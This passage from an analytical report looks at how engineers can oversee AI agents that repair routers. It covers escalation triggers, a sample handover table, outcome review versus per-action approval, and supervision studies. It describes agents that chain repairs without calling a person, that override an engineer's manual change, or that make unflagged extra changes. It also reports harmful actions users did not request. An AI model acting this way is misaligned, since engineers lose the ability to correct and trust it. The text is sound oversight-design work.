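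However, the agent may not notice, as in the earlier example where switching off the interface to A overloaded the link to B. The overload then appears as a new fault, and the agent may start another repair without connecting the fault to its first one. It could continue this way until it reaches its hourly limit. If a new alarm appears soon after the agent makes a change, the agent should treat the alarm as a possible result of that change and call a person.

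Repairs that keep succeeding never meet any of the conditions for calling someone. An agent could restart the session with B every few days for months, since each recurrence counts as a new fault. The agent can also reach its daily limit for one target without calling anyone, because the list includes only the hourly limit for all targets. An operator should add both cases to the list. For the first, it could require a call after the same repair has succeeded three times in a month.

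None of the conditions for calling an engineer depends on how long users have been without service. An agent could spend 15 minutes collecting data and consulting the model before it has to call one, and the engineer then needs several minutes to get online. A timer would solve this. If users lose service, the agent should alert the engineer at once and work on the fault while she logs in.

### A handover for R1

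Smith and Pai require six items in every call for help. In an invented example, the link to A starts corrupting packets at 3:10 a.m. The agent switches off the interface, but the finance team's year-end transfer is running and fills the link to B. The company has told the agent to check B after such a change and allows rollbacks during convergence.

| Item | Handover sent at 3:16 a.m. |
|---|---|
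| Problem | Since 3:10, the interface to A has corrupted 4% of incoming packets. Normally it corrupts almost none. Highest severity. |
| Actions taken | 3:12: switched off the interface to A. 3:14: the link to B was full and dropping packets, so switched the interface back on. 3:15: the session with A reopened. |
| AI analysis | Probably a damaged cable or a failing optical part. The cause of the high traffic on B is unknown. |
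| Recommended next steps | Do not switch off the interface again while traffic is high. Ask A for the error count at its end, then inspect the cable. |
| Current state | Both sessions are up. R1 has about 60% of A's routes. Packet corruption continues. |
| Urgency | High. Users are losing packets. |
| *Agent's status (added)* | Paused on R1 until an engineer restarts it. No change of its own remains in effect. |
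| *Not checked (added)* | The cable, A's equipment and planned work at either provider. |

An engineer could read this handover in two minutes, and if she knows about the year-end transfer, she can explain the traffic on B. After reading it, she knows where to start, but she still lacks the awareness she would have gained by working on R1 all night.

The draft does not require the last two items. The agent's status matters because the draft only bars an agent from repeating the same repair after it calls for help, so it may still try a different one while the engineer is working. Smith and Pai forbid automated actions that override a person's configuration change, but an agent may not know that a person made the change. If the engineer switches off an interface by hand, the agent could treat that as a fault. Pausing the agent on that router until the engineer releases it would avoid the struggle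 that Hochstein fears.

The order of the items matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view. The draft lists the AI's analysis ahead of the device's current state. Putting the measurements first and the AI's analysis last would be better.

A shared fault could also produce too many handovers. If 1,000 agents each sent one, an engineer would need about 33 hours to read them at two minutes each. Software should combine them into a single report that groups routers with the same symptoms.

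### Reviewing outcomes instead of actions

Many people who accept that approval becomes a habit think engineers should stop approving individual actions. Nispel argues in *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that people should instead check outcomes, confirm that the agent stayed within its limits and give it feedback. In his example, an agent fixes a network policy at 2 a.m. and an engineer reads a summary of its changes and reasoning in the morning.

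He contrasts this with a poorly built agent that makes three additional changes without flagging them, so the engineer misses them. Outcome reviews therefore need complete records. The reviews also come too late to help when a change disconnects the office at 2 a.m., so software still has to block or reverse harmful changes overnight.

Some evidence supports giving people fewer and larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of its requests for permission to take individual actions. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach rather than because they spotted a danger, but they were clearly paying more attention to the plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft wants agents to refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people.

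Anthropic also compared real programming sessions that its safety software had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they are not overall rates of harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would include most routing changes.

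People can also supervise without approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. This works in programming because the user is often at the keyboard and can usually undo a mistake before it reaches customers. It doesn't work if an agent changes a router while the engineer supervising it is asleep and can't interrupt.

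Setting limits in advance also depends on people choosing useful ones. Yan compared three ways of supervising the simulated assistant.

| Method | Actions beyond the task that participants or their rules blocked | Requests for approval per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 60% | 18 |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 54% | 10 |
| Set rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 |

Participants who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, while people who had to decide on every action approved 40%. Yan added some participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

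The result is evidence that rules may not protect people who do not commit to them. It is weaker evidence against the limits in network operations, where engineers can write and test an allow list together and the draft supplies strict defaults. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered. But professionals can also set poor limits. About half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

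Engineers who only review outcomes would still lose practice at diagnosing faults. Bainbridge suggested letting operators briefly control the process by hand in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A network team could similarly give engineers the readings from a few recent faults and ask for a diagnosis before showing them the agent's. Comparing the two diagnoses would also reveal some of the agent's mistakes. Bainbridge advised against deliberately making the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She expected the most successful automated systems to need the most operator training, since their operators would rarely have to step in.
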